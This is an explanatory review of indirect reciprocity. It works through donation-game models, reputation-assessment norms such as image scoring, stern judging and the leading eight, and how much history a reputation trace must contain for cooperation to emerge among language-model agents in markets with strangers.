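# What reputation traces must contain for cooperation norms to emerge among AI agents

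## The donation game and what a reputation trace contains

Indirect reciprocity means helping someone because help given now makes later help from others more likely. It is one of the standard explanations of why people cooperate with strangers they will probably never meet again. Computer scientists have recently taken it up, as software agents built on language models begin to deal with one another on behalf of different users. A stranger can reward past help only after learning about it, and researchers still disagree about what that information must include.

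### A game for strangers

Most of the research uses the donation game, in which a donor chooses whether to pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. If *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, helping leaves the donor at −1 and the recipient at +3, a combined gain of 2. Refusing leaves both at 0. A donor who cares only about the present encounter will refuse, because 0 is better than −1, however deserving the recipient may be.

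If two people each play both roles with the other, the result is a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both help and 0 if both refuse. If only one helps, the helper gets −1 and the other gets 3. Refusing is better by 1 whatever the other person does.

Repetition between the same two people offers one way out. Under direct reciprocity I help you because you helped me, and this can sustain help if the chance of another meeting exceeds *c*/*b*, here one third. Under indirect reciprocity I help you because you helped other people. (There is also an "upstream" variety, in which someone who has received help passes it on to a third person. That is a different mechanism, and it does not need a record of the recipient's conduct.)

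To study indirect reciprocity on its own, researchers have to prevent recipients from returning help to their donors. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a repeated donation game in which no pair meets twice and each player alternates between the roles of donor and recipient. They prove that if only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did, self-interested players always refuse to help. The same holds if everybody sees everything but the game has a known last round. Nobody has a reason to help in that round, so nobody has a reason to help in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

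With an open-ended game and a public record, help becomes possible. Suppose that one recorded refusal ends all future help for the person who refused. A donor who refuses now saves 1 and gets nothing afterwards. A donor who keeps helping pays 1 now, receives 3 in the next round, pays 1 in the round after that, and so on. If γ is the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the present one, the helper's stream of payoffs is

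−1 + 3γ − γ² + 3γ³ − … = (3γ − 1) / (1 − γ²),

which is above zero when γ is above one third. In general, the condition that Zhu and colleagues give is γ ≥ *c*/*b*. Universal refusal remains an equilibrium as well, so a public record makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

Donors must also see the record often enough to withhold help from those who refuse to give. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) cites the classic condition for a simple scoring rule, under which donors help only recipients whose past help has earned a high enough score. Such donors can resist being displaced by people who never give if *qb* > *c*, where *q* is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. With a benefit *b* of 3 and a cost *c* of 1, *q* must again exceed one third.

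### What a trace can show

A reputation trace is the information about past behaviour that a donor sees before deciding. Traces differ in several ways that the terms "more history" and "less history" don't distinguish, as a small example shows.

- Round 1: B gives to C.
- Round 2: A gives to B.
- Round 3: A is now the recipient, and the donor has never met A.

| Trace | What the donor learns about A | What the donor cannot tell |
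|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Whether A has ever helped anyone |
| A's latest action | A gave | How A's recipient had behaved |
| A's last several actions | A gave in round 2, plus any earlier gifts or refusals by A | How any of A's recipients had behaved |
| A chain of two links | A gave to B, who had given to C | What A did earlier, and how C had behaved |
| A score | A stands at, say, +1 | Whether that comes from one gift or from five gifts and four refusals |
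| A label | A is "good" | Which actions earned the label, and under what rule |
| A verbal report from B | B calls A generous | Whether B is honest, and what B left out |

The number of A's own actions in a trace and the depth of its chain are separate quantities, but the literature sometimes uses the same number for both, so a "trace length" of three is hard to interpret without knowing whose actions it counts. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, a full trace had three links. One donor read that the recipient had given 60% of its resources to a second agent in round 3, that the second agent had given 50% to a third in round 2, and that the third had given 50% to a fourth in round 1. Only one of these three actions was the recipient's. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used a history of three rounds, but in its simpler condition the history covered the partner's own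 past interactions. A deeper condition added those of the partner's past partners, and of their partners in turn.

Everyone in the example gives, which makes A easy to judge. Suppose instead that B refused C, and A then refused B. A donor who sees only A's latest action sees a refusal. A donor who sees the two-link chain also knows that B had refused C, so A's refusal may have been justified. But the chain doesn't show whether C was a notorious defector whom B was right to refuse. Each added link raises the same doubt about the next person in the chain.

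Mathematical models usually avoid this regress by giving everybody a current label. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025), each player is either good or bad, everyone agrees on which, and the judgement of a donor's new action can depend on the recipient's current label. One binary label thus summarises a long chain of events, but it is only as reliable as the rule that produced it, and a donor who sees only the label cannot check whether it is right.

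A score holds less information than the full history but more than a label. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) let each player keep an integer score for every other player, which ranges from −5 to +5 in one example. A good action adds a point and a bad one removes a point. When a player decides whether to help, anyone with a score of zero or above counts as good. Someone at +4 can therefore lose a point unfairly and still receive help, whereas one unfair judgment could change a simple label from good to bad.

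A reputation score does not show how much evidence supports it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) separates the level of a reputation, meaning how favourable the evaluations are, from its maturity, meaning how much observed behaviour supports them. The same rating can come from a handful of interactions or a long history, and the two cases deserve different amounts of trust. The distinction matters most where an agent can abandon an identity with a bad reputation and start again under a new one, because the new identity has a short record.

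A verbal report can combine an account of an action with the witness's opinion of it. In the system that Zhu and colleagues built, a witness broadcasts such a report to other agents in one of five tones, from approving to harshly critical. The message can include context that a score cannot, but it can also be false.

### Two meanings of "second-order"

The term *second-order* appears in this field in two senses that have little to do with each other on their face.

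First-order information is what the partner did. Second-order information is how the people whom the partner helped or refused had behaved. In the example, "A gave" is first-order and "B, who received it, had given to C" is second-order. Experiments on people often supply the second-order part as a ready-made reputation. For example, Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, told participants whether a recipient had donated in all of the previous five rounds or in none of them. Vallinder and Hughes's agents saw the raw action and had to draw their own conclusions. Both kinds of report count as second-order information, though the agents' task is harder.

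First-order free riders take help and never give it. Second-order free riders help everyone, including defectors, and leave it to others to withhold help. While everyone around them is helpful, they earn the same as more discriminating donors, namely 2 over one turn as donor and one as recipient, so nothing stops their numbers from drifting upwards. When a defector arrives, it gains 3 every time it meets an unconditional helper and never gives up the 1 that helping requires. If there are enough unconditional helpers, defecting earns more than any other behaviour.

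If the record shows only what a donor did, someone who refuses to help a defector looks the same as someone who refuses out of greed, and suffers for it later. Schmid and colleagues write that people then have no incentive to withhold help from a recipient with a low score. Helping everyone is safer, so donors benefit from second-order free riding. Second-order information is the usual proposed remedy, because it could let observers recognise a justified refusal, which should not damage the donor's reputation. But this information does not solve the problem if donors see it and ignore it.

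### When helping amounts to a norm

From here on, a norm is a shared rule for judging and acting that holds even when individuals are tempted to break it. Glynatsi and colleagues formalize a norm as an assessment rule, which turns observed actions into reputations, and an action rule, which specifies whom donors should help. Such a norm is stable if a very small minority who act differently earn strictly less than everyone else.

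For a large class of norms, their test reduces to simple arithmetic. Suppose donors help the good and refuse the bad, and judgements depend only on the donor's latest action and the recipient's label. The long-run value of a good reputation is then exactly *b*, one extra benefit. Helping costs 1 and a good reputation is worth 3, so helping a good recipient is worthwhile only if it raises the donor's chance of being judged good by more than one third. Helping a bad recipient must raise that chance by less than one third, or donors will find it worthwhile to help bad recipients too and the threat of refusal will disappear.

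A cooperation norm should produce a good deal of help and remain stable when individuals look for a better strategy. A population of unconditional helpers helps 100% of the time, but the first defector to arrive earns more than any of them. Tewolde and colleagues found a milder case of this problem among language models. In single encounters with no reputation at stake, the older model GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of their games, while the newer models nearly always defected. When the researchers simulated a population shifting towards whichever models earned most, the more cooperative ones disappeared. Universal refusal is perfectly stable, but it produces no help.

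A norm *emerges* only if the agents arrive at it without anyone giving them the rule. Vallinder and Hughes therefore gave their agents a trace but no definition of a good reputation. They let the best-earning half of each generation survive and showed the survivors' strategies to the newcomers.

### Agents that deal with strangers

The question matters in practice because AI agents increasingly deal with counterparts they know nothing about. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents represented both buyers and sellers in a one-week classifieds market among the company's employees. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents haggled over books for staff in six offices. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a vast economy of this kind to arise spontaneously and to move too fast for direct human oversight. If an agent in such a market can cheat a stranger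 and move on, users on both sides have reason to care what its next counterpart can see of its past behavior.

ERC-8004 is a public registry, already running on several blockchains, that gives AI agents identities and collects feedback about them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents by mid-May 2026, most of them placeholders. The registry stores each piece of feedback on the blockchain as a score with up to two free-form tags, and marks it if the reviewer withdraws it. Further context is optional and is kept in a separate file. In the terms used above, this is a first-order score, and it is not yet reliable. Depending on the blockchain, the researchers flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as showing signs of coordinated fake identities.

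Theory mostly suggests that a richer record would do better. Tateishi and Imada summarise decades of modelling as finding that indirect reciprocity cannot sustain cooperation without second-order information. The behavioural evidence is much less consistent. In one experiment they review, Milinski and colleagues found that people treated defectors the same whether or not they could see how the defectors' recipients had behaved. In another, Bolton and colleagues found that cooperation was highest when people had that information.

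Results for language models are split in much the same way. When Vallinder and Hughes cut their trace from three links to one, cooperation grew less strongly among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and did not emerge among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents. Tewolde and colleagues found the opposite ordering with a later set of models. On a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (full cooperation), agents averaged 0.321 when they saw only their partners' own interactions and 0.227 when they saw the deeper record. This gap is small relative to the variation in the results, so it is weak evidence that depth does harm, but there is no sign of the benefit expected from theory.

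## What a donor must know to tell a justified refusal from a selfish one

A deeper record is expected to help because a shallow one failed. Image scoring treats helping as good and refusing as bad, whoever the recipient is, so an observer needs only first-order information. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) simulated players whose scores start at 0, rise by one when they help and fall by one when they refuse. Receiving help does not change a player's score. Each player has a threshold, *k*, and helps anyone whose score is at least *k*. On a scale from −5 to +5, a player with a *k* of −5 helps everybody, and a player with a *k* of +6 helps nobody.

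In one run, 100 players met in 125 random pairs per generation and left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. Each act of help gave the recipient ten times what the donor lost. After 166 generations, every player had a threshold of 0, the strictest threshold at which a newcomer with no record still receives help.

Everyone in that run could see every score. When only about ten onlookers saw each encounter, cooperative strategies were less common in larger groups. Over very long runs, they made up 90% of the total in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. In a larger group, a donor is less likely to know anything about the recipient.

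Nowak and Sigmund derived the condition *qb* > *c* from a simpler version, in which a player's score is the player's latest action as a donor. Discriminators help anyone whose latest action was to help, and anyone they know nothing about. Defectors never help. A donor who refuses loses *b* later only if the next donor has heard about it, which happens with probability *q*, so *qb* must exceed the *c* that the refusal saves. The game must also last long enough for reputations to matter. If each player is the donor in about half of the rounds, the average number of rounds must exceed (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*). With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, that means more than two rounds if donors know every score and more than five if they know half of them. As *q* falls towards one third, the required number grows without limit.

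This condition compares discriminators only with people who never give, so it doesn't show whether a discriminator would do even better by giving to everyone, including defectors.

### What it costs to refuse a defector

Suppose players alternate between donor and recipient, and another round follows each one with probability *w*. Everyone's latest action is public, and donors help anyone whose latest action was to help. A is the donor, and the recipient, B, is a known defector.

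If A refuses, A keeps *c* but looks like a defector in the next round and receives nothing. If A helps, A loses *c* and receives *b* in the next round, if there is one. After that, A is a donor again and a new action replaces the old one on the record, so the choice has no later effect. Helping B is therefore worth *wb* − *c*, and refusing B is worth 0.

B's own conduct does not affect this calculation. If *wb* is greater than *c*, A should help everyone, and if *wb* is less than *c*, A should help no one. If the two are equal, A loses nothing by helping the good and refusing the bad, but gains nothing either.

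With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and a 90% chance of another round, helping the defector is worth 2.7 − 1 = 1.7, so A should help. With a 20% chance, helping is worth 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so A should refuse, even if the recipient is good. A should help only when *w*, the chance of another round, is above 1/3. If donors know only a fraction *q* of the records, or if only some donors discriminate, A loses less by refusing and this threshold rises, but it is still the same for good and bad recipients.

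A score that adds up many actions doesn't remove the difficulty. A donor at +4 can refuse a defector and stay well above 0, but can refuse a good recipient just as safely and save just as much. Nowak and Sigmund tried donors who also looked at their own scores and stopped helping once these were high enough. When everyone could see every score, the most common strategy was to help only if the recipient's score was at least 0 and the donor's own score was below 1. Once their own scores reached 1, these donors refused good and bad recipients alike. Donors helped in 55% of encounters.

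Nowak and Sigmund knew that a discriminator loses a point by refusing someone. Leimar and Hammerstein (2001) made this into an objection in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*. They argued that using image scoring would not be in any individual's interest, and that much of its success in simulations came from genetic drift, meaning random changes in how common each strategy is.

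The weakness is easy to miss because discriminators have nobody to refuse when everyone discriminates. Unconditional helpers, the second-order free riders, can therefore become common through drift alone. Suppose only 20% of the population still discriminates and the game is long. A defector who arrives gets 3 from four donors in five, an average of 2.4 for each turn as recipient, and never gives anything up. Everyone else gets 3 and gives up 1, which leaves 2. The defector does better whenever discriminators make up less than one third of the population, which is *c*/*b* again.

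Nowak and Sigmund saw this happen in their longer runs, in which one offspring in a thousand adopted a random strategy. Discriminators displaced defectors, unconditional helpers drifted in among the discriminators, defectors returned, and the cycle repeated. When the researchers left unconditional helpers out of the simulation, cooperation lasted much longer.

Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, showed that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once people sometimes fail to help when they mean to, because one accident sets off a series of refusals. Suppose A means to help but has nothing to give, and gets a bad score. The next donor refuses A and gets a bad score too, and so does whoever refuses that donor. If everyone helps only people with good scores, everyone knows every score and 5% of intended gifts fail, the share of people with a good score shrinks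 by 5% in every round. It falls below half after 14 rounds.

Unconditional helpers can stop this slide, because they keep giving and so keep earning good scores. One might therefore hope for a stable mixture of helpers and discriminators. Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, worked out what each type earns in such a mixture. In their model everyone is a donor once and a recipient once in each round, and *g* is the share of players with a good score. The payoffs satisfy

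discriminator − defector = (1 − *q* + *qg*) × (unconditional helper − defector).

The factor in brackets is the fraction of encounters in which a discriminator tries to help, which it does when the recipient is unknown or known to be good. This fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the discriminator's payoff always lies between those of unconditional helpers and defectors. Whichever of those two earns more therefore also earns more than discriminators.

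For example, suppose 60% of the population discriminate and 40% help everyone, with *b* = 3, *c* = 1, all scores known and 5% of intended gifts failing. About 88% of people then have a good score. In each round an unconditional helper earns 0.67 more than a lone defector would, and a discriminator earns 0.60 more. Selection therefore favours unconditional helpers, who without mistakes could spread only by drift. They stop gaining when discriminators are down to about 35%, where defectors do exactly as well as everybody else. A slight chance dip in discriminators is then enough for defectors to take over. Brandt and Sigmund found that this holds however the number of rounds varies, and even if discriminators are suspicious of people they know nothing about.

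Some changes to the game let image scoring sustain cooperation. Brandt and Sigmund proposed that people get to know more scores as they grow older. Discriminators then refuse more often each round, but the score they carry into a round reflects the previous round, when they refused less. They therefore save more by refusing than they lose through a lower score, and a mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers can keep defectors out if information is good enough. In *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, Roberts (2015) let donors choose whom in their group to help, whereas earlier models had assigned them a recipient. Cooperation was then almost complete, because a donor who can choose can pass over a defector by helping someone else, without a refusal going on record. Some records of a partner's own behaviour also sustain cooperation in games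 with different payoffs. In the ordinary donation game with assigned recipients, the usual solution is to change how observers judge refusals.

### Adding the recipient's reputation

An observer who knows the recipient's reputation can judge a refusal to help a bad recipient differently from a refusal to help a good one. *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (Xia, Gracia-Lázaro and Moreno, 2020) compares four rules. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, and the other three use it in different ways. The table gives the donor's new reputation in each of the four possible cases.

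| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

The four rules are the same for good recipients. When the recipient is bad, they differ on whether a donor may refuse without blame and whether a donor who helps deserves credit. Simple standing is the most tolerant rule and shunning is the strictest.

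A's decision about B now comes out differently. Let everyone agree on who is good and who is bad, and let donors help the good and refuse the bad. A good reputation is then worth *wb*, or 2.7 with a 90% chance of another round, and a gift still costs 1. If B is good, helping is worth 1.7 and refusing is worth 0 under every rule, as before. If B is bad, A faces these payoffs:

| Rule | Help B | Refuse B | Advantage of refusing |
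|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 2.7 − 1 = 1.7 | 0 | −1.7 |
| Simple standing | 2.7 − 1 = 1.7 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Stern judging | −1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Shunning | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the three rules that take account of the recipient's reputation, A does strictly better by helping good recipients and refusing bad ones, as long as *wb* is greater than *c*. Refusing a bad recipient is better by *c* under simple standing and shunning, and by *c* + *wb* under stern judging. Simple standing lets A keep both the money and its good name when it refuses. The advantage is larger under stern judging because A would also lose its good name by helping.

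Under shunning, a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whether or not he or she helps. Refusing gives the donor a higher payoff, so the incentive is right, but the rule still doesn't treat the refusal as justified. Mistakes therefore spread through a population of discriminators just as they do under image scoring, because the two rules differ only in how they treat help given to a bad recipient, and discriminators never give such help. If 5% of intended gifts fail, the share of good reputations again shrinks by 5% a round, unless observers sometimes call a bad act good by mistake.

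Under simple standing and stern judging, a mistake harms only the reputation of the person who made it, because anyone who then refuses to help that person stays good. A discriminator gets a bad reputation only by failing to help a good recipient. If *r* is the chance that an intended gift goes through, the share of good reputations settles at 1/(2 − *r*), which is a little over 95% when *r* is 0.95.

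Second-order free riders, who help everyone, also do worse than discriminators. Each time they meet a bad recipient, they give up 1 unit of payoff that a discriminator keeps, and under stern judging they also lose their good reputation. This disadvantage depends on there being bad recipients. In a population that never made mistakes, unconditional helpers would earn as much as discriminators and could drift in, even under stern judging. A steady rate of mistakes gives discriminators bad recipients to refuse, and therefore an advantage over unconditional helpers. Consistent with this, Panchanathan and Boyd found that a standing strategy is stable when errors occur, while image scoring fails.

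This solution requires more information in the record. To judge A's refusal to help B, an observer has to know B's reputation at the time. If B has since made amends, B's present reputation would make A's refusal look selfish. An observer who works from raw actions also has to trace the chain of recipients back from B. Brandt and Sigmund point out that people can shorten this task by relying on rumour, but that this leads to more misunderstanding and manipulation.

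### The leading eight

To find out what would work besides simple standing and stern judging, *The leading eight* (Ohtsuki and Iwasa, 2006) searched every rule that lets an observer consider the donor's action, the donor's reputation before acting and the recipient's reputation. Each of the three can take two values, so there are eight cases to judge. Each case can lead to a good or a bad reputation, which gives 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. A donor deciding whether to help knows only the two reputations, so there are four situations and 2⁴ = 16 action rules. Combining the assessment and action rules gives 256 × 16 = 4,096 norms.

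For each norm, Ohtsuki and Iwasa asked whether a population that followed it would help at a high rate, and whether anyone could earn more by behaving differently. Eight norms, now called the leading eight, passed this test even when the benefit of help was only slightly greater than its cost. The table shows how observers judge donors under these norms.

| Donor's reputation before acting | Recipient's reputation | Donor helps | Donor refuses |
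|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Either | Good |
| Bad | Bad | Either | Either |

Five of the eight judgements are fixed. The other three can each go either way, which gives eight combinations. Under every action rule, all donors help good recipients, and good donors refuse bad ones. When both people are bad, it makes sense for the donor to help only if helping would restore the donor's good reputation and refusing would not.

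Ohtsuki and Iwasa describe four functions that the eight norms share. The norms maintain cooperation, since good people who help each other stay good. They identify defectors, because anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad at once. They allow justified punishment, because a good donor can refuse a bad recipient and stay good. They also allow apology and forgiveness, because someone who has become bad, perhaps by accident, can become good again by helping one good recipient.

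Image scoring and shunning both fail on the third of these functions, because under either rule a good donor who refuses a bad recipient becomes bad. They agree with the eight successful rules on all the other judgements that the eight share, so the treatment of justified refusal is what separates them from those rules.

Two of the eight norms do not use the donor's own earlier reputation. For these, the last two rows of the table have to match, so refusing a bad recipient must always be good, and helping one must be either always good (simple standing) or always bad (stern judging). The other six norms are third-order, meaning that observers judge at least one action differently depending on whether the donor was good or bad beforehand.

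This extra information can close a loophole in simple standing and stern judging, under which a defector who refuses everybody regains a good reputation whenever the recipient is bad. Under some third-order norms, a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient stays bad. The loophole matters more when more people are bad. If discriminators follow simple standing or stern judging and 5% of intended gifts fail, just under 5% of people are bad at any time. In a long game, a lone defector then earns about 0.14 per two turns, one as donor and one as recipient, whereas a discriminator earns about 1.8. Closing the loophole would remove the defector's 0.14. If half the population were bad, however, a defector would have a good reputation half the time.

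Bad reputations are rare, which also helps to explain why three of the judgements can vary. In the same example, two people with bad reputations meet only about once in 440 encounters, so what the norm requires of them hardly matters. The search assumed that everyone always agrees about everyone else's reputation, but most of the eight norms become unstable when people form private opinions from imperfect observations.

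### How complex a norm has to be

Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of cases that observers have to judge and squares the number of possible assessment rules. There are 4 possible rules if observers consider only the donor's action, 16 if they also consider the recipient's reputation, and 256 if they consider the donor's reputation as well. A fourth fact raises the number to 65,536. A larger set of rules might contain better norms, but people or software agents would have to collect the extra information and apply it correctly.

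Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018), in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, tested whether the additional information is worth having by extending the usual model to let norms use past reputations. They found a pattern shared by the norms that promote cooperation. Of the norms with this pattern that reached the highest level of cooperation, above 90%, the simplest did not use past reputations. Its advantage was especially clear when the researchers penalized complex decisions.

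This is good evidence against adding older labels to a current one, but it does not show that a short list of raw actions would work as well as a current label. The label summarizes history that a donor lacks when they see only one action and know nothing about its recipient.

Earlier work had also favoured a simple norm. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) let norms evolve through mutation and multilevel selection, in which groups as well as individuals compete. The norm that emerged was stern judging, under which punishment is relentless but forgiveness is prompt. Pacheco and colleagues link its success to its lack of ambiguity, since in every situation one action leads to a good reputation and the other to a bad one.

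Santos and colleagues' result and the leading eight both suggest that an observer needs to know only what the donor did and the recipient's reputation at that moment to be able to apply a norm that is stable and highly cooperative. Knowing the donor's own previous reputation sometimes helps but is not essential.

### Groups with more than one other member

In the donation game, the single recipient is either good or bad. A group can contain both good and bad people, so it isn't obvious what a good person should do. Wei, Wang and colleagues studied this problem with a public goods game in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026). Each member of a group decides whether to contribute 1 to a common pool. The total is multiplied by a factor *R*, greater than 1 but smaller than the size of the group, and everybody gets an equal share whether or not they contributed.

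With three players and *R* = 2, each earns 1 if they all contribute. If one contributes nothing, that player earns 1.33 and the other two earn 0.33 each. Everybody benefits from the pool, so a contributor can't withhold help from the free rider alone. The only available punishment is to stop contributing, which also hurts the innocent third player.

Wei and colleagues searched three-player norms exhaustively, much as Ohtsuki and Iwasa had done for pairs. An observer sees the player's own reputation, how many of the two co-players have good reputations, and whether the player pays. That makes 12 cases to judge and 4,096 assessment rules, which combine with 64 action rules to give 262,144 norms. The model included three kinds of mistake, each at a rate of 2%: players failing to pay when they meant to, observers assigning a good reputation in place of a bad one, and observers assigning a bad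 reputation in place of a good one.

Wei and colleagues found 656 stable cooperative norms at *R* = 2. As they made cooperation less profitable, the number fell to 250 at *R* = 1.5 and 128 at *R* = 1.1. These 128 had also been the most cooperative at *R* = 2, with payoffs above 91% of the maximum. They all follow a principle that the researchers sum up as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Everyone should pay when all the co-players are good, and anyone who doesn't becomes bad. If exactly one co-player is bad, a good player should stop paying and keeps a good reputation.

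To stop free riding from spreading, players have to respond to even one bad member in their group. Defectors are rare when they first appear, so a lone defector nearly always lands in a group whose other members are good. Under a more lenient extension of the leading eight, in which good players refuse to pay only if all their co-players are bad, those other members would hardly ever refuse, and the defector would go on collecting. Groups with several bad members seldom form in a cooperative population, so the successful norms differ in how they treat them.

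The principle fixes five judgements whatever the size of the group. For a pair, this leaves 8 − 5 = 3 judgements open, which gives 2³ = 8 norms, exactly the leading eight. For three players, 7 remain open, which gives 2⁷ = 128 norms. For four players, 11 remain open, which matches the 2¹¹ = 2,048 norms that Wei and colleagues found to be the most cooperative in that game. In every case, a good person has to be able to withhold help from a bad one without being taken for a defector. In a group, an observer can recognise a justified refusal only if the record shows whether any of the other members had a bad reputation at the time.

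Cooperation is also more fragile in groups than in pairs because it can depend on how many players start with good reputations. With two players, a population that follows a given norm always settles at the same level of good reputations, however many players were bad at the start. But under 12 of the 128 three-player norms, a population that starts with too few good players ends up with almost everyone bad and almost nobody cooperating. Under these norms, bad players can regain a good reputation only in groups with enough good members, or only by cooperating when both co-players are good, and such groups become very rare. Wei and colleagues found this collapse when observers wrongly assigned bad reputations far more often than good ones, for example at rates of 5% and 0.01%. In the case they examined most closely, it no longer occurred once the first rate was at most about 20 times the second.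 Occasional undeserved good reputations make defectors harder to identify, but they also help a population recover after most of its members have become bad.

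## How far back a trace must reach

An observer who sees only actions must trace the chain of recipients back from B to decide whether A was right to refuse B. In *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) object to standing rules in general for this reason. They point out that the chain can be endless, and doubt that many societies have so much information.

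### A chain of refusals

Suppose C refused D, then B refused C, then A refused B. An observer sees just these three refusals and applies simple standing, under which only refusing a good recipient is bad.

| | If D was good | If D was bad |
|---|---|---|
| C, who refused D | Bad | Good |
| B, who refused C | Good | Bad |
| A, who refused B | Bad | Good |

The verdict on A depends on D's conduct, which isn't in the record. Recording a fourth action would show what D did, but if D also refused someone, the verdict would depend on that person's conduct instead.

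An act of help stops the regress, because under simple standing a helper is good regardless of whom they helped. If C had helped D, then C was good, B was wrong to refuse C, and A was right to refuse B. In general, the observer goes back along the chain to the first act of help it finds and counts the refusals along the way, including A's. A is good if the number is even and bad if it is odd.

Under other rules the chain ends elsewhere.

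| Rule | Going back from A, the chain ends at |
|---|---|
| Image scoring | A's own action |
| Simple standing | The first act of help |
| Shunning | The first refusal |
| Stern judging | Someone whose reputation the observer already knows |

Under stern judging, a donor who helps gets the same reputation as the recipient, and a donor who refuses gets the opposite one. D's reputation therefore passes along the chain to A, reversing at every refusal, and an observer can't work out A's reputation from any number of actions without knowing D's. Even an unbroken series of gifts doesn't show that A is good, because the first gift may have gone to a defector. The lack of ambiguity that Pacheco and colleagues see in stern judging helps only an observer who already knows the recipient's reputation.

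A known starting point, such as a newcomer whom everyone counts as good, ends the chain. But the chain may be long before it reaches a newcomer. If one recipient in ten is a newcomer, 35% of ten-action chains don't include one.

Third-order norms also use the donor's own earlier reputation, so they can require records of many more actions. To judge how donor A treated recipient B, an observer must know the reputations both had beforehand, and each of those depends on an earlier action and the reputations of the two agents involved. Going back three steps can take 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 actions, and ten steps can take 1,023.

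### How many actions are enough

A rough calculation shows how often a chain leaves the question open under simple standing. Suppose people help with probability *p*, independently of one another, and A's latest action was a refusal. A chain of *n* actions then fails to settle A's reputation only if the other *n* − 1 actions are refusals too, which happens with probability

(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1).

For three actions, the number Vallinder and Hughes showed their agents, this figure is 0.01 if people help 90% of the time and 0.25 if they help half the time. In the second case, it takes eight actions to bring the figure below 0.01. Short chains therefore work best where people already cooperate and are less useful while a norm is still emerging.

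But refusals are not independent, because donors refuse people who have refused others. In the earlier example, everyone follows simple standing, helps the good and refuses the bad, and 5% of intended gifts fail. Slightly under 5% of encounters end in a justified refusal, and equally many end in an accidental failure to help a good recipient. An observer who sees only that A refused somebody can therefore do no better than chance at judging whether the refusal was justified.

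Adding B's latest action to the trace makes A's refusal much easier to judge. If B was bad, that action must have been a refusal, whereas if B was good, there is only a 5% chance that it was. So if B had helped someone, B was good and A's refusal was unjustified. If B had refused someone, the odds are about 20 to 1 that A's refusal was justified. The same reasoning applied to longer traces gives the following figures for cases in which A refused.

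| Actions in the chain | Cases in which the actions alone don't settle A's reputation | Cases in which the observer's best guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 0.1% |

The third action resolves most of the open cases but doesn't improve the best guess, because after three refusals in a row the odds are even again. Two actions are nearly enough here, at least for observers who know how often mistakes happen. The figures also assume that nobody is a committed defector or an unconditional helper.

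### More actions with one step of context

A record can also list more of the partner's own actions, with a little context for each, as in a model by Xia and colleagues. Its 2,500 players sit on a grid and interact with their eight nearest neighbours. Each starts as an unconditional helper, a defector or a discriminator, with equal probability. The record holds a player's last five actions and shows whether the recipient of each had helped in its own previous action.

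Discriminators mark each of the five actions as good (1) or bad (0) under one of the four rules. The latest mark makes up 16.5% of the score, and the average of all five makes up the other 83.5%. A player with three good marks, including the latest, scores 0.165 + 0.835 × 0.6, or about 0.67. Discriminators help anyone whose score is above a threshold.

This record stops the regress after one step by treating everyone who refused as a defector, whatever the reason. If B rightly refused a defector and A then refuses B, simple standing gives A an undeserved good mark.

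Stern judging did worst in this model. With a cost of 1, it allowed cooperation only when the benefit was about 9 or more and the threshold was low. Defectors collect good marks by refusing one another, so discriminators with a low threshold help them. Discriminators with a high threshold mostly refuse one another as well.

A higher threshold increased cooperation under simple standing but reduced it under image scoring and shunning. Under simple standing, defectors earn some good marks by refusing to help other defectors, but helpers and discriminators earn almost only good marks, so a demanding threshold separates defectors from the other two.

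Xia and colleagues fixed the memory at five actions and left the effect of its length to future research, so their results don't show whether five actions are better than one. They do suggest that extra actions don't make up for unreliable context. The grid and the threshold may also explain part of the difference from earlier results on stern judging.

### A label in place of the chain

A shared label makes the chain unnecessary. When C refuses D, everyone updates C's label using D's current one and can then forget about D. When B refuses C, they update B's label in the same way, and B's label is then the only history they need to judge A. This also works for stern judging, because each update carries the starting reputations forward.

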